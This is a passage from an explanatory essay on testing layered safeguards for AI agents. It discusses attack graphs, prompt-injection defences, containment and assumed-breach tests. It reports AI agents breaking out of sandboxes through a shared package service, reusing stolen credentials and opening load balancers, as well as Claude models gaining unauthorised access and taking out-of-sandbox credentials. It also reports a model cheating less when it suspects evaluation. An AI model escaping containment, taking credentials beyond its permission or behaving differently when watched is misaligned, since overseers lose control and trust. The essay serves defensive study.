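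Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, worked through a larger example for NIST. A company has a web server open to the internet, a database behind an internal firewall, and staff workstations that can reach both. Each has one known flaw, and an attacker has a 47% chance of taking over the database. Fixing the web server lowers this only to 43%, because the attacker can still trick an employee into visiting a malicious page and reach the database from that employee's workstation. Blocking the workstations' access to the database lowers it to 12%. This protects the database as well as fixing the workstations would, even though they remain as easy to take over as before.

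The percentages are rough because Singhal and Ou converted a three-step rating of each flaw's difficulty into chances of 20%, 60% and 90%, and expected administrators to estimate how often staff visit malicious sites. The calculation gives every attacker the same chance at each step, so it includes causal dependence but not attacker selection. Singhal and Ou also list loops in the graph and unknown flaws as unsolved problems. OpenAI's agents used several unknown flaws in the package service, which a graph of known flaws would have missed. A defender can still draw the arrow by assuming that someone will eventually take over the service and asking what they would find there.

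*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts the graph-drawing program that Singhal and Ou used so that it can handle applications made of several AI agents. The developer records which agents take input from outside, which tools each can use, and which exchange messages or share a memory. The program combines these facts with known weaknesses of the underlying models to work out the routes an attacker could take. For a trip planner and an automatic email responder, it found multi-step routes that ended in stolen data or misled users.

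### Denying access

Least privilege means giving a person, program or agent only the permissions that the current task needs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats it as the basic guideline for agents and recommends withdrawing or narrowing permissions when the task ends. *ToolFence* (2026) issues permissions for one action and one recipient. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, an injected instruction to pay Mallory fails because the agent has permission to pay only Alice, which it can then do. The attacker gets nothing, even though the injection deceived the model.

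The intrusion at Hugging Face offers some evidence that narrow permissions limit what a breach yields. One agent's temporary credential let it read about the machine it had taken over, but the cluster denied its requests for stored secrets. Most of the effort goes into preparation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that every tool declare its scope, side effects and level of risk, and that sensitive tools offer a preview and a way to undo. Somebody has to write and maintain all this, and a permission that is slightly too narrow blocks legitimate work.

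Giving each system its own credential limits what an attacker can reach after one theft. Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors was unaffected by the 2026 theft because it had separate credentials in a separate repository. Short-lived credentials limit how long a theft stays useful. If half of the stolen credentials in the example expired before attackers could use them, both layers would fail 3% of the time instead of 5%. OpenAI's agents held Hugging Face's VPN credential for almost 27 hours before using it to join the private network, so a one-day limit would have made that copy useless. But they might have acted sooner if they had known about the limit, or gone back for a fresh copy.

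Expiry dates on credentials don't help when the attacker steals the means of making new ones, as the agents did with the package service's signing key. Frequent replacement also creates work and chances for error, as when Cline's staff deleted the wrong token.

Dividing a network into segments removes arrows from the graph by letting each machine reach only the machines it needs. The database example shows how much this can achieve. But employees who had a good reason to use a removed connection need another way to do their work. The segments also need openings for shared services, such as OpenAI's package service, and these can undo much of the benefit.

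If two layers have separate administrators, one stolen administrator account doesn't open both. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mostly from failures. An attacker who controlled Hugging Face's clusters could get the credentials for both safeguards on its source code, so separate administrators would have helped there only if they had also stored their credentials separately. Separate administration also takes more staff and slows repairs that involve both layers, and the delay may matter most during an attack.

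### Denying information

An attacker can learn from a refusal which layer blocked the request and why. To hide which layer it was, McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every layer even after one has blocked the request, so that response time doesn't reveal which one it was. This uses extra computation on requests that will be refused anyway.

Hiding the reason for a refusal has a greater drawback, because honest users don't learn it either. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for guardrails, which are safeguards that check each of an agent's actions before it happens. In its example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after a notice from the landlord, but an attacker has added to the notice an instruction to send the money to a different account. If the guardrail refuses without explanation, the agent gives up and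 the rent stays wrong. If the guardrail explains that a new recipient must appear in two records, the attacker forges a second record. A safer message is that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. This lets the agent correct the payment without giving the attacker a condition that a false claim could meet.

Man and colleagues measured the effect of explaining refusals in simulated tasks where the attacker read every message and adapted. Attacks succeeded in 30.3% of scenarios when the guardrail gave a fixed refusal, and in 39.3% when it explained its refusals, following hand-written rules about what to withhold. Users' tasks succeeded only 1.5 percentage points more often with the explanations.

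This comes close to the randomised test described earlier, because only the message changed while the guardrail and the attacker stayed the same. But the agent also reads the message, so some of the nine-point rise may come from the agent finding its own way to follow the injected instruction. On another benchmark, where the attacker could not read the messages, explanations raised attack success only from 1.2% to 2.7%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but the smaller rise on the second suggests that most of the nine-point rise came from what the attacker learned.

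Man and colleagues then had the guardrail learn what to disclose by practising against an attacker that was also learning. Attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time, almost as rarely as with the fixed refusal, and users completed 9.8 points more of their tasks under attack. The guardrail had also learned new rules for what to block, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages. In another comparison, with a stronger model as the guardrail, they kept the learned decisions and changed only the message. Learned messages raised the share of tasks that users completed under attack from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success stayed at about 22%. Developers may therefore be able to give users helpful explanations without helping attackers much, though the hand-written rules that most developers would try first did worse than disclosing nothing.

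The practice worked only if the attacker could read the messages during training. When Man and colleagues hid them, attacks on the finished guardrail succeeded 39.5% of the time, no better than with the hand-written rules. They trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

An agent that reads a stranger's web page and can also send email gives the page's author a way to send email through it. Separating the two jobs, as the hypothetical insurance company did with its assistant, removes that route. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes the best-known version, CaMeL. Ordinary program code, which injected instructions can't override, enforces the rules about what may pass between its two models.

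*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a simple form of this in which one agent read untrusted material and another held the dangerous tools. Splitting the work cut the injection success rate by a factor of 323, and putting the reader's summaries into a fixed format reduced it to zero. Still, 63.7% of the summaries contained material from the injection. The format kept the second agent from acting on that material, but the study didn't test attacks written to survive the format.

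That omission matters because fixed attacks can make a system look much safer than it is. In experiments by Man and colleagues, a standard set of prewritten injections succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against two leading models, even without a guardrail. An attacker that adapted, and could also alter the user's messages, succeeded 66–74% of the time. The zero in the two-agent study is therefore good evidence that the system resists common injections, but weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

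The main drawback is that the agent with the tools has less information. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) write in *Twin Agent* that earlier designs often made agents less useful and needed a lot of engineering for each task. Their design uses two nearly identical agents. One explores untrusted material and passes short hints to the other, which acts. Because the agents are similar, the second needs little information from the first, and a short hint gives an attacker less room to insert instructions. They report that the design prevented injections on two benchmarks while keeping most of the agents' usefulness.

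*PACE* (2026) also keeps untrusted material away from actions the user has authorised. Its defence had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in another 14. The paper warns that a system that restores a blocked action to be helpful may also restore the connection that the separation removed. A developer who adds such a repair step should therefore check the whole design again.

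### When safety engineers count a layer as independent

Engineers in process plants routinely use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often a particular accident will happen. They estimate how often its first fault occurs and multiply that by the failure rate of each layer that could stop the accident. A layer counts only if inspectors can check it and it can stop the accident by itself, regardless of what started the accident or whether the other layers have failed. If a broken pressure sensor starts the accident, an alarm connected to the same sensor doesn't count.

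IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in these plants, requires engineers to assess whether common-cause and other dependent failures between the layers are rare enough to meet the plant's safety target. It also lets them count the ordinary control system, as a protection layer, for at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

The International Atomic Energy Agency divides the protection of a nuclear plant into five levels: preventing faults, controlling them, containing accidents, limiting severe damage, and protecting the public after a release. The agency requires the levels to be as independent of one another as practicable. Ee and colleagues use Fukushima as an example of what goes wrong when they are not. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's external power lines, and the tsunami that followed disabled both the emergency generators and several backup batteries.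 The owner could have kept some of the generators and batteries working by waterproofing them or moving them to higher ground.

These rules assume that nobody is trying to make the layers fail, so they carry over to an attacker only in part.

| Rule in safety engineering | Does it carry over to an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Layers share no equipment | Yes, but "equipment" has to include credentials, administrators, stored secrets and software updates |
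| The event that starts the accident can't disable the layer | Yes, if the event is an attacker taking full control of the layer before |
| Layers differ in design | Partly: this helps against a shared flaw but not against a stolen credential |
| Spare copies stand ready | Hardly: whatever defeats one copy usually defeats the others |
| Failure rates come from operating records | No: attackers choose the conditions in which a layer fails |
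| Inspectors can check the layer | Yes, and more often, because both systems and attackers change quickly |

The rule about the starting event is the most useful for designers because it excludes causal dependence. Under that rule, the network barrier in the invented company would not count as a second layer, since an attacker who controls the shared service can get the barrier's password. Nuclear plants also have the advantage that operators can usually shut down the reactor and bring it to a safe state. A developer can likewise stop a test of an AI agent, but cannot stop a stolen model that a thief is running elsewhere.

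### A containment proposal from 2016

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered how to test an AI with human-level or greater intelligence and unknown aims. The potential attacker is the AI itself, which starts inside the safeguards. They proposed nesting the layers so that the AI can probe an outer layer only after breaking the inner one. Developers would put most of the detection in the outer layers, where the AI would have trouble finding or disabling it, and would stop the test before the AI could use what it had gained.

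This arrangement keeps the AI from studying or practising on the outer layer in advance, and any contact with that layer is a sign of a breach. It also makes the outer layer's stand-alone failure rate almost meaningless, because no attacker will reach that layer without breaking the one before it.

The protection fails if the AI can learn about the outer layer in some other way or bypass the layers in between. Babcock and colleagues warned that an AI might bypass them through its outputs, for instance by persuading an operator or hiding an attack in an image that other software opens. They also required that tests running at the same time be unable to communicate and that nothing an AI stores survive into the next test. OpenAI's package service met neither requirement in 2026. Once one agent had found a way through, many others could use it, and the July 19 agents found a key left behind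 by an earlier test.

Babcock and colleagues distinguished light containment measures, which take about as much effort as using a software library, from heavy ones, which make the AI much less useful or much harder to develop. They thought light measures were enough for research in 2016 but probably not for an AI that could improve itself.

### OpenAI's remedies

After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It is now rebuilding the sandboxes and the clusters they run on, assuming that an attacker may already control any single program, service or machine. High-risk code must run inside virtual machines and may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of online material for particular tasks. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and it plans to have its own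 models attack the research systems continuously.

Another remedy is meant to stop programs and compromised services from changing their own network limits, because a limit offers little protection if a breach also gives permission to change it. On July 19, agents used stolen credentials to set up load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. Load balancers pass traffic from the internet to machines inside, so these may have exposed part of the company's internal systems.

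The remedy most relevant to dependence between safeguards is a second layer of network isolation. One set of controls applies to the sandbox and another, which OpenAI describes as independent, applies to the whole cluster, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox should still face the cluster's controls.

Whether the two layers are independent depends on what an attacker would gain by taking full control of the sandbox layer. That layer should contain no account, key or update system that can change the cluster's rules. The two layers should run different software, so that one flaw doesn't expose both, and the cluster's alarms should go somewhere the sandbox layer can't reach. OpenAI's technical report does not describe who administers each layer or what the two have in common, so outsiders can't check these points from it.

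Even two completely separate layers would have to let the same approved services through. An agent that took control of the service that supplies online material could get out through it, as other agents did through the package service in July, even if both layers worked as intended. OpenAI's plan to isolate, restrict or replace such services may therefore matter as much as the second layer of isolation.

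The most direct evidence would come from running the randomised test described earlier, with one group of testers given full control of the sandbox layer. If that group gets past the cluster's controls no more often than the other group, breaching the sandbox layer gives little help, at least to attackers like those testers. Both groups might still succeed through a flaw that the two layers share, so OpenAI would also have to test the same attacks on each layer.

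## How should layered safeguards be tested?

Developers can attack each layer separately, attack the whole series from outside, or run an assumed-breach test. In that last test, the attacker starts with whatever breaching an earlier layer would have provided, and developers measure how well the next layer holds.

Testing each layer separately measures how often it fails on its own. These tests are easy to repeat and show which layer needs repair, but they can't reveal whether a breach of one layer helps an attacker past the next, because no tester starts with anything gained by breaching another layer.

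Attacking the whole series includes the effects of every kind of dependence between layers, but few attacks reach the later layers, so testers learn little about them. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, 300 attacks produce about 30 attempts on the second layer and three on the third. Even if the third layer stops all three, its failure rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If the first layer fails only once in 1,000 attacks, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 gets past it, in which case the testers learn nothing about the layers behind it. Likewise, McKenzie and colleagues point out that when a chatbot's input filter refuses a request, nobody learns whether the model or the output filter would have stopped it. One strong layer in front of two useless ones can therefore score as well as three strong ones, until somebody finds a flaw in the strong one.

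An assumed-breach test measures the conditional failure rate directly, though only for the gains the testers receive. It doesn't show how often real attackers would obtain those gains.

An incident at Anthropic shows what such a test could find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a company's models. For about two weeks, they had access to models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which ran without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. A tester with a contractor's key could have discovered this, but testing the filters on Anthropic's public products would not have revealed it.

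### An assumed-breach test of three layers

Suppose an AI agent runs in a sandbox. A network barrier separates the sandbox from the company's research network, where a login-protected server holds the weights of an unreleased model.

Testers first need to list what an attacker gains by breaching each safeguard. They can build a copy of the system, take full control of the sandbox, and write down everything they find there, then do the same for the barrier. The list should include information and permissions as well as passwords. They can also add items from past incidents, such as a signing key or notes left by other agents.

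The testers then divide the attackers into five groups:

| Where the group starts | What it holds | What its results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Nothing | The sandbox's stand-alone failure rate |
| At the network barrier | Nothing more | The barrier's stand-alone failure rate |
| At the network barrier | The sandbox's gains, such as stored passwords and a network map | The barrier's conditional failure rate |
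| At the server's login | Nothing more | The login's stand-alone failure rate |
| At the server's login | The sandbox's gains and the barrier's, such as an administrator's token | The login's conditional failure rate |

Attackers need a position from which to reach the barrier, so testers should give both groups the same position and vary only what else they hold. For the reasons given earlier, testers should choose attackers who can breach the preceding layers and assign these other gains at random. Each group also needs attackers who haven't worked on the barrier before, because earlier attempts would have taught them about it. This is easier with AI agents, because testers can start every agent from the same saved state.

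For each attempt, the testers record whether the layer failed, how long the attacker took, which gains the attacker used, and whether an alarm led anyone to respond. They also record anything new the attacker found, since it may belong on the list of gains. When the attacker is an AI agent, they need to note whether it tried at all, because if it never enters the stolen password, the test doesn't show whether the barrier would reject it.

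Suppose 10 of 100 attackers get past the barrier without the gains and 40 of 100 get past with them. The gains raise the barrier's failure rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 41 points. The testers can then repeat the experiment, removing one gain at a time, to find out which ones matter.

Smaller effects take far more attackers to detect. About 30 attackers in each group would usually be enough to show a rise in the success rate from 10% to 40%, but a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 in each group. A small test that finds no difference therefore rules out only a large difference.

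The 40% figure also applies only if every attacker who breaches the sandbox finds the gains. If only half do, the barrier's conditional failure rate is 25%, halfway between 10% and 40%. Testers can measure this proportion in the first group if they let attackers who breach the sandbox search it.

These tests are risky because they give capable attackers real advantages. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The models ran without the safeguards of the released versions, which is standard in such tests. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An assumed-breach test should therefore use credentials that work only inside the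 copied system, and someone should check that the system is isolated before the test starts.

### What 300 attempts without a failure can show

Suppose 300 attackers try a layer and none gets through. If the layer's true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.99%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n attempts without a failure is about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a layer fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million attempts without a failure.

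The calculation requires the attempts to be independent. If each of ten testers repeats one method 30 times, they have tried only ten methods, and the ceiling is closer to 26%. Running one AI model 300 times may have the same effect.

Testers also have to notice every failure. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents. It later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, finding none in 300 attempts puts the failure rate below about 2%, rather than 1%.

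The hardest condition to meet is that future attackers must resemble those in the test. Suppose one in 200 of the prompts testers might write defeats a filter. A test of 300 such prompts has a 22% chance of finding none that work, in which case the testers would correctly report a failure rate below 1%. But an attacker who can try 1,000 prompts has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it every time, which raises the filter's failure rate against that attacker to nearly 100%.

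Adaptive attackers can develop an attack on one system and then use it on another. McKenzie and colleagues developed a staged attack on one set of safeguards, and it succeeded on 33% of harmful requests against another set they hadn't practiced on. They warn that a time-limited red-teaming exercise, in which hired or volunteer testers attack a system, could severely overestimate the system's security. Developers should therefore report how much effort the testers spent as well as how often they succeeded.

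Assumed-breach tests are still worth running because their results can be multiplied. If 300 attackers fail at each of the three layers, each test puts a ceiling of about 1% on that layer's breach rate, with 95% confidence. The three ceilings multiply to about one in a million, provided the attackers at the barrier and the login started with what they would have gained by breaching the earlier layers. The conditions above still apply, and the confidence that all three ceilings hold is somewhat lower than 95%. If the attackers started without those gains, the tests support only the sandbox's 1% ceiling for the whole series.

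### Official guidance and a worked safety case

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and judge whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can come from attacks on all the safeguards combined or on individual components, so the guidance permits joint testing but does not require it. It leaves out security against model theft, although a thief would bypass several of the safeguards it does cover.

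The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that testing everything at once is often impractical, and recommends testing some components separately and combining the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm.

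One red team attacks every safeguard except account bans. The developer doesn't actually ban these testers, because they would then spend less time looking for flaws, but tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how long a banned user would need to get a new account. The developer then uses the total time to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down:

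p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests answered, Q is the number an attacker could make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the attacker's chance of success after a given time without and with safeguards, respectively. If 100 requests would take 10 days without safeguards and evasion adds 30 days, an attacker on day 40 has the same chance of success as one facing no safeguards on day 10.

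This method avoids multiplying failure rates and tests most of the layers jointly, but the delays from successive bans can still depend on each other. Suppose an attacker is banned five times. If replacing each account takes two days, the bans add ten days. But if the attacker spends the first two days finding a way to replace accounts that then takes only an hour, all five bans add little more than two days. Clymer and colleagues require the estimate for bans to be conservative, which could cover this if the second red team kept replacing accounts after its first success.

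They also simulate something close to an assumed-breach test, in which a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards suddenly becomes available and the assistant behaves as if it had none. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. They acknowledge that the model is simple and its inputs highly uncertain, and that the argument works poorly for harms that need only a few requests.

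### What the developers publish

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations largely cover safeguards in the model itself and do not address the whole series of safeguards, including access controls and monitoring. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that red-teaming should target the safety of whole systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes early attempts by developers and outside researchers to estimate the risk that remains when controls are combined.

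Anthropic publishes the most detail, and its practice varies between documents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, but because these tests covered only one layer, they don't show how often such requests would get past the complete product.

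Other Anthropic tests cover layers together. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the system card for Fable 5.1, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the less capable model that Fable hands some requests to. A test of Fable's main model alone would have missed those attacks, though a weaker model may give an attacker less useful help. Customers with access to both Fable and Mythos could also compare the two, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards.

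Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers harm that its models might do on their own initiative. It breaks the risk down into the probability that a model misbehaves, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that Anthropic fails to prevent. Each factor can depend on the one before, as in the chain rule, so the breakdown doesn't assume independence. But the values rest largely on arguments, many of which share the premise that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if that premise were false.

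Mowshowitz also disputes the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from a widespread fault it didn't know about. He argues that such a fault has already escaped detection, so Anthropic is unlikely to have prevented its effects. This objection seems right, because a fault that got past one set of checks is more likely than an average fault to get past the next, as is true of attackers.

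Anthropic measured two stages of its internal monitoring in series. The first stage flags suspicious behaviour, and the second removes false alarms before people review the rest. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems the first had caught. Testing the first stage alone would have made the monitoring look much better than it was.

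OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less about how safeguards fail together. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported a separate result for each missing safeguard, so it is unclear how often they would all fail together. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of safeguards on models from 2025, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had given decent evidence of robustness but not a full safety case, and that Google DeepMind had given almost no information. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), proposes safety cases based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities or, once it has them, on measures to prevent misuse. The plan does not include a measured failure rate for the layers together.

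### Does an agent take a gain that lies within reach?

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in which it deliberately weakened a sandbox and checked whether models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

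These figures measure whether an agent takes an advantage that is available to it. They are not failure rates for the sandbox, which Anthropic had weakened on purpose, and they don't show whether the credentials would have defeated another layer. The improvement also doesn't protect against a human attacker, who would nearly always use a password they found. Even when agents act on their own, a low rate matters if there are many of them. If each of 50 agents had a 3.1% chance of taking a credential, there would be a 79% chance that at least one did, and if the agents shared a message board, that one could pass the credential to the rest.

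The lower rate may also partly reflect the test itself, because a model that suspects it is being tested may leave a credential alone for that reason. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK government test in which a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

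An experiment in the August risk report supports this worry. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. Mowshowitz reports that this model cheated significantly less on one set of impossible coding tasks when researchers presented them as an evaluation of cheating, and that its reasoning often mentioned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. Nobody has shown that the same effect explains the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Testers could make the scenarios harder to distinguish from ordinary work and check whether the rate rises.

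### A short form for reporting combined risk

A developer could report the results of an assumed-breach test in one table. This one uses invented results for the sandbox, barrier and server, with 100 attackers in each group:

| Layer | Stand-alone failure rate | Conditional failure rate | Gains tested | Gains not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 10% | Same, as the first layer | None | Notes left by other agents |
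| Network barrier | 10% | 40% | Stored passwords, network map | Control of the barrier's software updates |
| Server's login | 10% | 80% | The same, plus an administrator's token | The key that signs new credentials |

The rates match those in the earlier stolen-password example, so the combined failure rate is again 3.2% if attackers always find the gains tested. The developer should also state who the attackers were, how long they had, and whether they could adapt. The same model may have different safeguards in different products, so GovAI's report recommends separately assessing each major way of offering it. A developer may therefore need several such tables.

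The list of untested gains would show outside evaluators which attacks to try first. This would be especially useful because, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report, these evaluators often get limited access and information and little time.
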